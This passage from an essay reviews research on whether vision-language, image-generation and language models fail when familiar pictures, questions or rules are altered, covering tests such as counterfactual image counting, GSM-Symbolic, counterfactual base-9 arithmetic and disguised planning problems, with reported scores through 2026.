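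Later models of the same type have nearly closed the remaining gaps. Google's CoCa reached 82.7 percent on ObjectNet and 90.2 percent on ImageNet-A in 2022. By 2025, Meta's Perception Encoder scored about 88 percent on ObjectNet, slightly more than on ImageNet.

### An animal with an extra leg

By then skeptics had a new variant. Vision-language models are language models that also accept pictures and can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed these models pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes, and asked neutral counting questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

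They tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged 17.05 percent accuracy on the altered ones.

| Altered subject | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.3 |
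| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces at the start of a game | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 |

The optical illusions came with yes-or-no questions, so 50.9 percent is about what guessing would give. Without the illusions, the average is about 11 percent. In three out of four cases the models gave the answer that is normally true, such as four legs for a dog. Neither asking them to double-check nor first showing them examples of altered animals helped much.

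Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes the image, and it got the leg count right 95 percent of the time. The information about the extra leg was therefore present, but the models didn't use it in their answers. Removing the background, which helps a model recognize the subject, raised the average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent. This also suggests that recognition causes the errors, because once a model has identified a dog, it answers from what it knows about dogs.

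GPT-5 did no better. On a different collection of edited pictures, in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), it counted correctly in 93.2 percent of the originals and 15.1 percent of the altered versions. Then some models improved quickly. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports scores on Vo and colleagues' test in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and on its product page, *Seed2.0*.

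| Model | Score on Vo and colleagues' test (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6 |

ByteDance had an interest in the comparison, and its page does not explain how it averaged the seven tasks, so the figures may not be strictly comparable with the 17 percent. Still, a difference in averaging would probably explain only a small part of a rise from 17 to about 80 percent in a year.

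The rise doesn't show that the habit is gone. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models on simple computer drawings of birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the altered animals rose from zero to between 22 and 35 percent, but they improved little on altered logos, flags and other objects. A company could therefore raise its score by training on similar pictures without removing the habit in general, and nobody outside ByteDance knows how much of the improvement came from such training.

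A test with new pictures is more informative. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, and kept most of the counts small so that difficulty with counting itself would not confuse the result. They gave 16 models four answers to choose from. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the normal pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people stayed above 97 percent on both. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6 and 62.1 percent.

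Models missed removed parts more often than added ones. When an animal was missing a leg, they gave the usual number about two times in three, compared with roughly one time in three or less when parts had been added. Telling the models that some pictures were digitally altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on in four smaller open-weight models added 3.8 points, but the largest commercial models may gain more. The claim that vision-language models answer from memory when a familiar thing looks wrong was true of nearly all of them in 2025 and of many in 2026. It is no longer true of the models that score best on Vo and colleagues' own pictures.

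### A horse riding an astronaut

Programs that draw pictures from a description faced the same kind of challenge. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and its picture of an astronaut riding a horse became famous. Google followed in May with Imagen, which it said had a deep level of language understanding. Marcus reported in *Horse rides astronaut* that when people reversed the prompt, Imagen failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

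One defender suggested that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the scene, and another that its training pictures contained too few like it. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, showed that Imagen could draw the picture if he worded the request differently. Marcus took this as proof of his point. He argued that since the program could draw the scene, the fault had to be in how it connected words to pictures. In his view, a program that succeeds with one wording and fails with another sensible one does not understand the second. He added that success with the original prompt might rest on something closer to keyword matching than to grammar, because "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" suggest the usual arrangement whatever their order.

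This is a sound argument about Imagen, though Marcus acknowledged that Google had not let him use it and that he was working from other people's examples. *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 more systematically on eight features of grammar, including word order, passives and negation. The wider issue is *compositionality*, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Marcus wrote that AI needed a system that could derive the meaning of a sentence from its grammar, and that nobody yet knew how to build one. This is a type (b) claim, that the method cannot succeed without a new idea.

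### A bet on five pictures

A few days later Scott Alexander made a bet on the question. He had written on his blog that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of these failures, and that he expected them to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor replied that the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two would use the best image generator either could access to make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The essayist Gwern would settle disputes.

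The prompts combined objects in unlikely ways, each in a specified style:

- a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth (stained glass)
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat (oil painting)
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail (digital art)
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick (3D render)
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball (pixel art)

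In the summer of 2022 no program got any of the test prompts right. That September, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Imagen. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI rates the output of AI systems, asked his staff to judge the pictures. They accepted only the one with the cat. Among other faults, the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim.

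| Date | Program | Prompts right, and who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander, and Gwern agreed he had won) |

After its second round, Surge AI wrote that it still expected the bet to be won by 2025, but wondered how well five prompts measured understanding. Judges could also disagree about the same program. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Imagen 3 with four correct prompts, one more than Alexander did. GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, which left little room for dispute.

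Vitor had named a demanding task and a date, and he clearly lost. Alexander was right about the bet, but his guess of a few months was off by more than two years. His guess about the cause held up better. DALL-E 2 and Imagen were separate programs that received a description in encoded form, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself. The generator worked without the explicit grammatical structures Marcus had thought necessary, which counts against his claim about the method, at least for scenes of this complexity.

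In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet on its terms but denied that compositionality was solved. Alexander himself gave an example in Marcus's favor. When he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, the result was not quite right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once, and expected programs to manage when they could plan a picture and check it in stages. Since a prompt can exceed any limit on length by adding another object, the two sides need to define "solved" before either can be right about it.

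Marcus's original prompt was harder to satisfy than the five in the bet. His *It's like déjà vu all over again* reports one correct horse and astronaut out of three from Google's Gemini, after several rounds of coaxing. His *Image generation* reports none out of four from Google's Imagen 4, released in 2025. The bet allowed ten tries and the best program available, so Alexander could win in the same year that a leading model still failed the simpler request.

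In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. The picture shows all four in the right order, plus an unrequested road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture doesn't show how often the program fails, but this one fulfills a harder version of the request that Imagen could not fulfill in 2022.

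## Do language models fail when familiar questions are altered?

Marcus complained that Imagen could draw a scene when people described it one way but not when they described it another way. Skeptics suspect that language models have the same weakness on written tests. This is easier to check in language models, because anyone can reword a question, or write a new one of the same type, and see whether the score drops. Researchers have done this since 2018 with tests of common sense and mathematics.

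### Tests of common sense and their replacements

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions made from video captions. Each question gives the beginning of a scene and four possible continuations. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she puts her fingers on the keys. People answered 88 percent of the questions correctly and the best models under 60 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

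The hard part of such a test is the wrong answers. People who write them fall into habits of length and word choice, and a program can learn to spot these without understanding the scene. Zellers and colleagues instead had a language model write 1,023 endings for each scene, and chose among them by *adversarial filtering*:

1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
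3. Run it on the second part, and swap some of the wrong endings it sees through for others that fool it.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier does little better than chance.

Paid workers then weeded out endings that were gibberish or as good as the real one.

Within a few months, BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, scored 86.7 percent on the test. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. When they showed BERT only the four endings, without the beginning of the scene, it still got 74.8 percent. When they kept the beginning but scrambled the words of each ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. BERT had mostly learned to recognize the style of the program that wrote the wrong answers, and the filter had missed this because its classifiers were weaker than BERT.

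HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, has the same format but longer texts, many of them from the how-to site WikiHow. A better language model wrote the wrong endings, and BERT filtered them. People scored 95.6 percent. BERT scored 47.3 percent after training on HellaSwag and 34.6 percent after training on SWAG. BERT's score was low partly because the filter had kept the endings that fooled it, but every other model did worse.

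Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing time a machine would need to match people, by extending the trend in the models' scores and computing time to human level. They arrived at a billion hours on a good 2019 graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. Running 100,000 such cards at once would cut that to about fourteen months. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 95 percent on HellaSwag, less than four years after the test appeared.

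The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in the early 2010s as an alternative to the Turing test. It uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019 the best systems got over 90 percent right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) explains that researchers built a new version, WinoGrande, because they thought these systems had come close to human scores without acquiring common sense. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), they collected about 44,000 sentences from paid workers and repeatedly removed those that more than three quarters of a set of simple classifiers got right, until 12,282 were left.

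| Test | Published | People (%) | Best model at launch (%) | Later score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | 88 | under 60 | 86.7 (BERT, 2018) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6 | 47.3 | about 95 (GPT-4, 2023) |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 94 | 79.1 | 91.2 (UNICORN, by 2022) |

WinoGrande remained harder for language models than HellaSwag. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on it, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), lower than a system called UNICORN had already scored.

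*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Marcus and Davis co-wrote, reports that UNICORN achieved its score "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The paper objects more specifically that slightly more than half of the filtered sentences no longer have their twins. A program that relies on word association tends to give both twins the same answer, and so gets one of them wrong. This is a good objection, and testing on complete pairs could answer it. The remark about little progress is harder to answer, because no result could count against the view of a critic who discounts every high score in advance.

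### A second set of grade-school problems

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent on a selection of them, and OpenAI's best system scored 55. By June 2024 the top models scored above 95 percent. The questions had been on the internet for almost three years by then, so there was reason to worry that the models had seen them in training.

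In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this by building a new version of the benchmark, as Recht and colleagues had done with ImageNet. Their set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model, and Zhang and colleagues kept it secret. They matched GSM8K's number of solution steps and the size of its answers, then checked whether the two sets were comparable. When 19 people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Another 14 people solved slightly more new problems than old ones in fifteen minutes. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

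Scores fell by up to about 8 points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did better on the old set at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both sets, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new one.

To test whether memorization was the cause, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.36, so memorization explains only part of the loss. Developers may also have trained models on similar problems, or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K. Models that had memorized questions could still solve new ones. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the problems it could not have seen.

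The suspicion that models had merely memorized the test was therefore partly true of some small models and false of the best ones. Mistral's largest model, for example, was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. The company is unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone, so the model had probably learned to do the arithmetic.

### Changed numbers and smaller kiwis

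The best-known challenge came five months later from a team mostly at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions. In one question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In the hardest version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get 25 percent off, so the answer is (6 + 7.50 + 10.50) × 0.75 = $18.

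A last set, NoOp, adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of questions that six of the 25 models got right.

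| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. They added that more training data would probably not help. When they trained one of the Phi models on problems with one extra condition, it improved slightly on those and got worse on problems with two. They are making a type (b) claim, about the method.

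The first drop, from new names and numbers, is the weakest evidence. A model that gets 90 percent of such questions right in the long run will score from about 84 to 96 on most random sets of 100, so a difference of three or four points may be luck. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in an appendix that their differences would not be statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions, though they did not think more testing would add much.

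Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, redid the analysis for 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline difficulty to test whether altering the question changes the odds of a right answer. The effect was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, and for five of those eight it disappeared under each of four other wordings of the instructions.

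Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contain larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question (for Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis, 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.41). Controlling for number size removed about half of the remaining significant effects. Much of the original drop was therefore noise or harder arithmetic, though a few small models do seem to perform worse when the numbers change.

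The NoOp drops, of 19 to 67 points, are far too large for this explanation. In March 2026, the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* described a rerun with the version of GPT-4o from the time of the original paper and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. The original drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then sorted the remarks and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. One rejected remark was that the goods had been on sale at another price last month, which a reader might take into account. On the 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, a statistically insignificant drop.

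GPT-4o also recovered, so improvements in models cannot be the cause. On this evidence, many of the 2024 failures were sensible readings of badly written questions. But the judge was itself a language model. If it called a remark ambiguous whenever the remark misled it, the filter removed exactly the questions that expose the weakness. The drop also vanished when a second AI judge kept 36 percent of the questions instead of 12, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The question of how many kiwis Oliver has is not ambiguous, so o1-mini's answer was wrong.

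People make this mistake too. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that nobody would expect so much variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. In a well-known French experiment from around 1980, researchers told young schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an answer.

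Newer models mostly ignore irrelevant remarks added to a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of alteration, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant material.

### Altered competition problems

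By 2024, grade-school problems no longer distinguished the best models from one another, so critics turned to harder ones. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered each of the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, in two ways. After a *simple* change the original solution method still works, while after a *hard* change it fails.

The equation x² − 5x + 3 = 0 shows the difference. Its two solutions add up to 5, the number in front of x with its sign reversed, so you can find their sum without solving it. If the 5 becomes a 7, the shortcut still works. If the question keeps the 5 but asks for the sum of the solutions greater than 1, the shortcut gives 5, but the right answer is about 4.3 because only one solution is greater than 1.

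On the hard versions, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost about 13. Some of their mistakes came from applying the old method where it no longer worked, the kind of error critics predict. But the hard versions also require more difficult mathematics, so a good student would lose points on them too. The size of the drop alone therefore doesn't show how much of it came from reusing the old method.

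By 2026 researchers were routinely using altered questions to check individual answers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition whose organizers reword problems, rename the variables, move the same mathematics to another subject, and add distractions or typing errors. Experts also alter some problems by adding a condition that contradicts the rest, so that the correct response is to report that no solution exists. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) classifies the results by a model's largest loss of accuracy on any type of rewrite of a problem it always solves in its original form. If the loss is at most 0.10, the original success counts as *robust*, and if it is 0.25 or more, as *spurious*. For example, if a model always solves the original and is right 90% of the time on most types of rewrite, but only 60% of the time when a distraction is added, its largest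 loss is 0.40 and its success is spurious.

Judging a model by the worst of seven results is stricter than using the average, since one low result is enough to fail. It also makes failures look common, because the worst of seven will sometimes be low by chance. The organizers list altered olympiad-level problems on which leading models lost accuracy, but we can't tell from a list of examples how often this happens.

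### From answers to proofs

Another way to alter a mathematics test is to require the reasoning as well as the answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular benchmark in 2024 and 2025, requires only a whole number between 0 and 999 for each problem. A model can find it by guessing correctly or by following a pattern seen in small cases. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires six full proofs, and graders deduct points for gaps in the argument.

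*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested leading reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO, whose problems were new when the first tests took place that March. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25 percent of the points, and every other model earned less than 5 percent. Several of these models had done very well on AIME, so critics could fairly say that right answers there had told us little about whether a model could justify them.

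The gap closed quickly. In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires proofs. It earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the olympiad's own coordinators graded the work. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) points out that the company had not entered the competition and had evaluated its model separately. Neither model was publicly available, and according to Tomorrow's World Today, no public model that researchers tried on the same problems scored more than 13 points.

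Public models caught up within the next year. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on each competition as soon as the problems come out, which leaves little time for contamination. Enterprise DNA reports the project's results for the 2026 USAMO: 95.24 percent for GPT-5.4, 74.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI models graded these proofs, whereas human experts graded those of 2025, so the two years are not perfectly comparable. The change of graders might move a score by some points, but it could hardly explain a rise from 5 percent to 95.

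*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) became the first to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI Achieves Perfect Score at International Mathematical Olympiad* (ABC Color, 2026) gives the same score for a Huawei system. According to *Caught Up With People* (InternetUA, 2026), only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, and an American investor who gave the problems to four other AI systems reported 42 out of 42 for each.

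*Proof or Bluff?* accurately reported "substantial limitations" in the models of its time, but these did not mean that language models could not learn to write proofs. The best unreleased models could do so within four months, and a public model could within a year.

### Riddles whose familiar answer is wrong

In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, never leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. If the farmer has only a goat and the boat holds both of them, one crossing is enough. In 2024, people on social media collected answers to this simpler version in which chatbots sent the farmer back and forth several times, sometimes with a wolf and a cabbage that weren't in the question. The wording was so close to the original puzzle's that the models gave the original solution.

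*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) ran a more careful test with a question that has no famous version. The question gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is a sister too. The strongest models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, often got such questions wrong despite high scores on standard reasoning tests. They could answer similar control questions, which rules out trouble reading the sentence or the numbers.

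Language models did fail on altered versions of familiar questions, which was embarrassing for models whose makers advertised their reasoning. It is less certain how far the failure persists, because nobody seems to have published a systematic count for the leading models of late 2026 on altered river crossings or the sibling question. These riddles were meant to expose answers that came from memory, but they are now so well known that models may get them right from memory too. A fair test would need new ones.

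### Where altered questions still cause trouble

The drops in accuracy that disappeared were on questions that stated a complete problem in ordinary language. Solving new word problems, handling an extra condition or writing a proof takes more skill than answering the old question, or at least skill instead of memory, and models have gained that skill.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions from several benchmarks and found that GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points on average in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering. Scores fell most on GSM8K. The paper's explanation is that models take in text as *tokens*, chunks that are often whole words, and a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. More capable models were still affected, and long reasoning seemed to make the problem worse. The test used only 100 questions per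 task, but a loss of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Models also have lasting trouble with questions that break an assumption readers normally rely on, such as that every number in a problem has a use, that a problem has a solution, or that a dog has four legs. Training on ordinary text and exams strengthens these assumptions because they are nearly always right. Greater problem-solving skill doesn't help a model that has misidentified the problem, and may even make it more likely to produce an elegant solution to a question that has none.

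## Do language models fail when the rules are changed?

Rewording a question doesn't change the method of solving it, but a skeptic can also change the assumptions behind that method, such as the number system, the starting position of the chess pieces or the order of the alphabet. Most game programs needed retraining after such changes, whereas anyone can tell a language model the new rule. The test is whether it then follows that rule or reverts to the usual one.

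### Sums in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues took eleven tasks that language models had some skill at and made a *counterfactual* version of each, which changed something people normally assume.

Their simplest example is addition. In base 10, the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and the digits run only from 0 to 8. When 27 and 62 are added in base 9, the right column is 7 + 2, or nine, which gives 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, which is nine again, so it also gives 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 stands for 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 stands for 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9. A model that falls back on base-10 addition will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

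A wrong answer might only mean that the model ignored the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, an easier question under the same rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's results when they asked it to think step by step. It scored between 90 and 100 percent on the checks for these six tasks.

| Task | What changed | Usual rule (% correct) | Changed rule (% correct) |
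|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61 |
| Recalling a note from a famous tune | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
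| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Half of the openings in the chess test were legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 barely beat that, even though it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops now stood. The other models did even worse at addition. GPT-3.5 fell from 99 percent in base 10 to under 10 percent in base 9, and Anthropic's Claude of early 2023 fell to about 1 percent.

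GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This is good evidence that the models' performance depended partly on how often a task appeared in their training data. But when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and reached 99.9 percent in base 8. They rightly concluded that reasoning and reciting can exist side by side.

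Some of the changed tasks are also a little harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician may find a note in the usual key first and then shift it. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected people could adapt given enough time. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, and they warned against dismissing ordinary test scores.

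No one seems to have published a rerun of all eleven tasks with the leading reasoning models. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) uses the same addition prompt and reproduces an answer in which a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. The model correctly gets 146 and checks the result by converting to base 10 (48 + 35 = 83). One correct sum doesn't establish a success rate, but the model's method is exactly the one Wu and colleagues hoped for.

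### Scrambled alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students at several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, the solver sees the letters a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m.

Language models have seen the alphabet in its usual order many times, so critics scrambled it. If b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a u c d and, near the end, runs r s t b v. Moving the last letter of r s t one step along then gives r s b instead of r s u. In Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people and several GPT models tried such puzzles with up to 20 letters out of place, and others with symbols instead of letters. On average, people did better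 than every GPT model in all cases, and much better on the simplest puzzles.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They ran their own test and agreed that GPT-4 did worse than people on scrambled alphabets. Then they tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It used them to look up each letter's position, and its accuracy rose to roughly the human level. They concluded that GPT-4 had understood the analogy but could not count reliably, which it had to do to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list.

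This reading is plausible, and it separates two skills that the scrambled alphabet tests together. But the people managed without a program, by looking at the list. Lewis and Mitchell also used comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. When a model passes those checks and still gets the puzzle wrong, trouble finding letters is probably not the whole explanation. The claim that GPT-4 would fail was true only when the model worked without a tool.

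### The same problem in disguise

Researchers can also make a task unfamiliar by replacing its words while keeping its logic. In the planning problem Blocksworld, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table, moving one at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, includes this problem and a copy, later called Mystery Blocksworld, that replaces the names of the actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. The two problems are identical for an ordinary planning program, because the way it works doesn't depend on names.

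*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) disguises a block-stacking problem by replacing the names of actions and facts with meaningless strings. One action, j4gv801gnu2it0yj, takes two objects and requires a46zhwykn6jvbabk to be true of the first and tv30k33pzoulq16w to be true of the second. In plain words, the hand can put one block on another if it is holding the first and nothing is on top of the second. The strings make this hard to see, but the problem still includes everything needed to solve it.

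GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain problems, which have three to five blocks and take at most 16 steps. Models of its time solved only a few percent of the disguised ones. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. In Logistics, a second planning task, about moving packages, the model solved 94 percent of the plain problems and 52 percent of the disguised ones.

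In a little over two years, the claim that language models cannot plan had become the claim that they plan much less well without familiar words. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested this on much harder problems and have since added models from 2026. They wrote 45 new problems for each of eight planning tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. The models had no tools, and the planning programs they were compared with had 30 minutes per problem.

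| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 had about a quarter fewer successes when the tasks were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 6 percent fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight tasks despite the disguise, including Blocksworld, which it recognized from the structure of the actions alone. But recognition can't explain much of Gemini's small drop, because its successes fell from 104 to 97 in the four tasks it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognized.

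Every model that solved a fair number of problems still solved fewer without meaningful words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reason for longer. The planning programs also need far less computing power, often only seconds on one processor, while the models need large clusters of graphics cards. These shortcomings don't revive the claim that language models can't plan, which *PlanBench*'s disguised problems had strongly supported in 2022.

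A disguise can also suggest an unrelated meaning, as when *Semantic Deception* (2025) hides additions behind misleading symbols. In one example, OpenAI's o3 worked out that it had to add 34,825 and 6,071 but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896, and the summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris. The paper presents this as a single preliminary trial.

### How many moves can a model write down?

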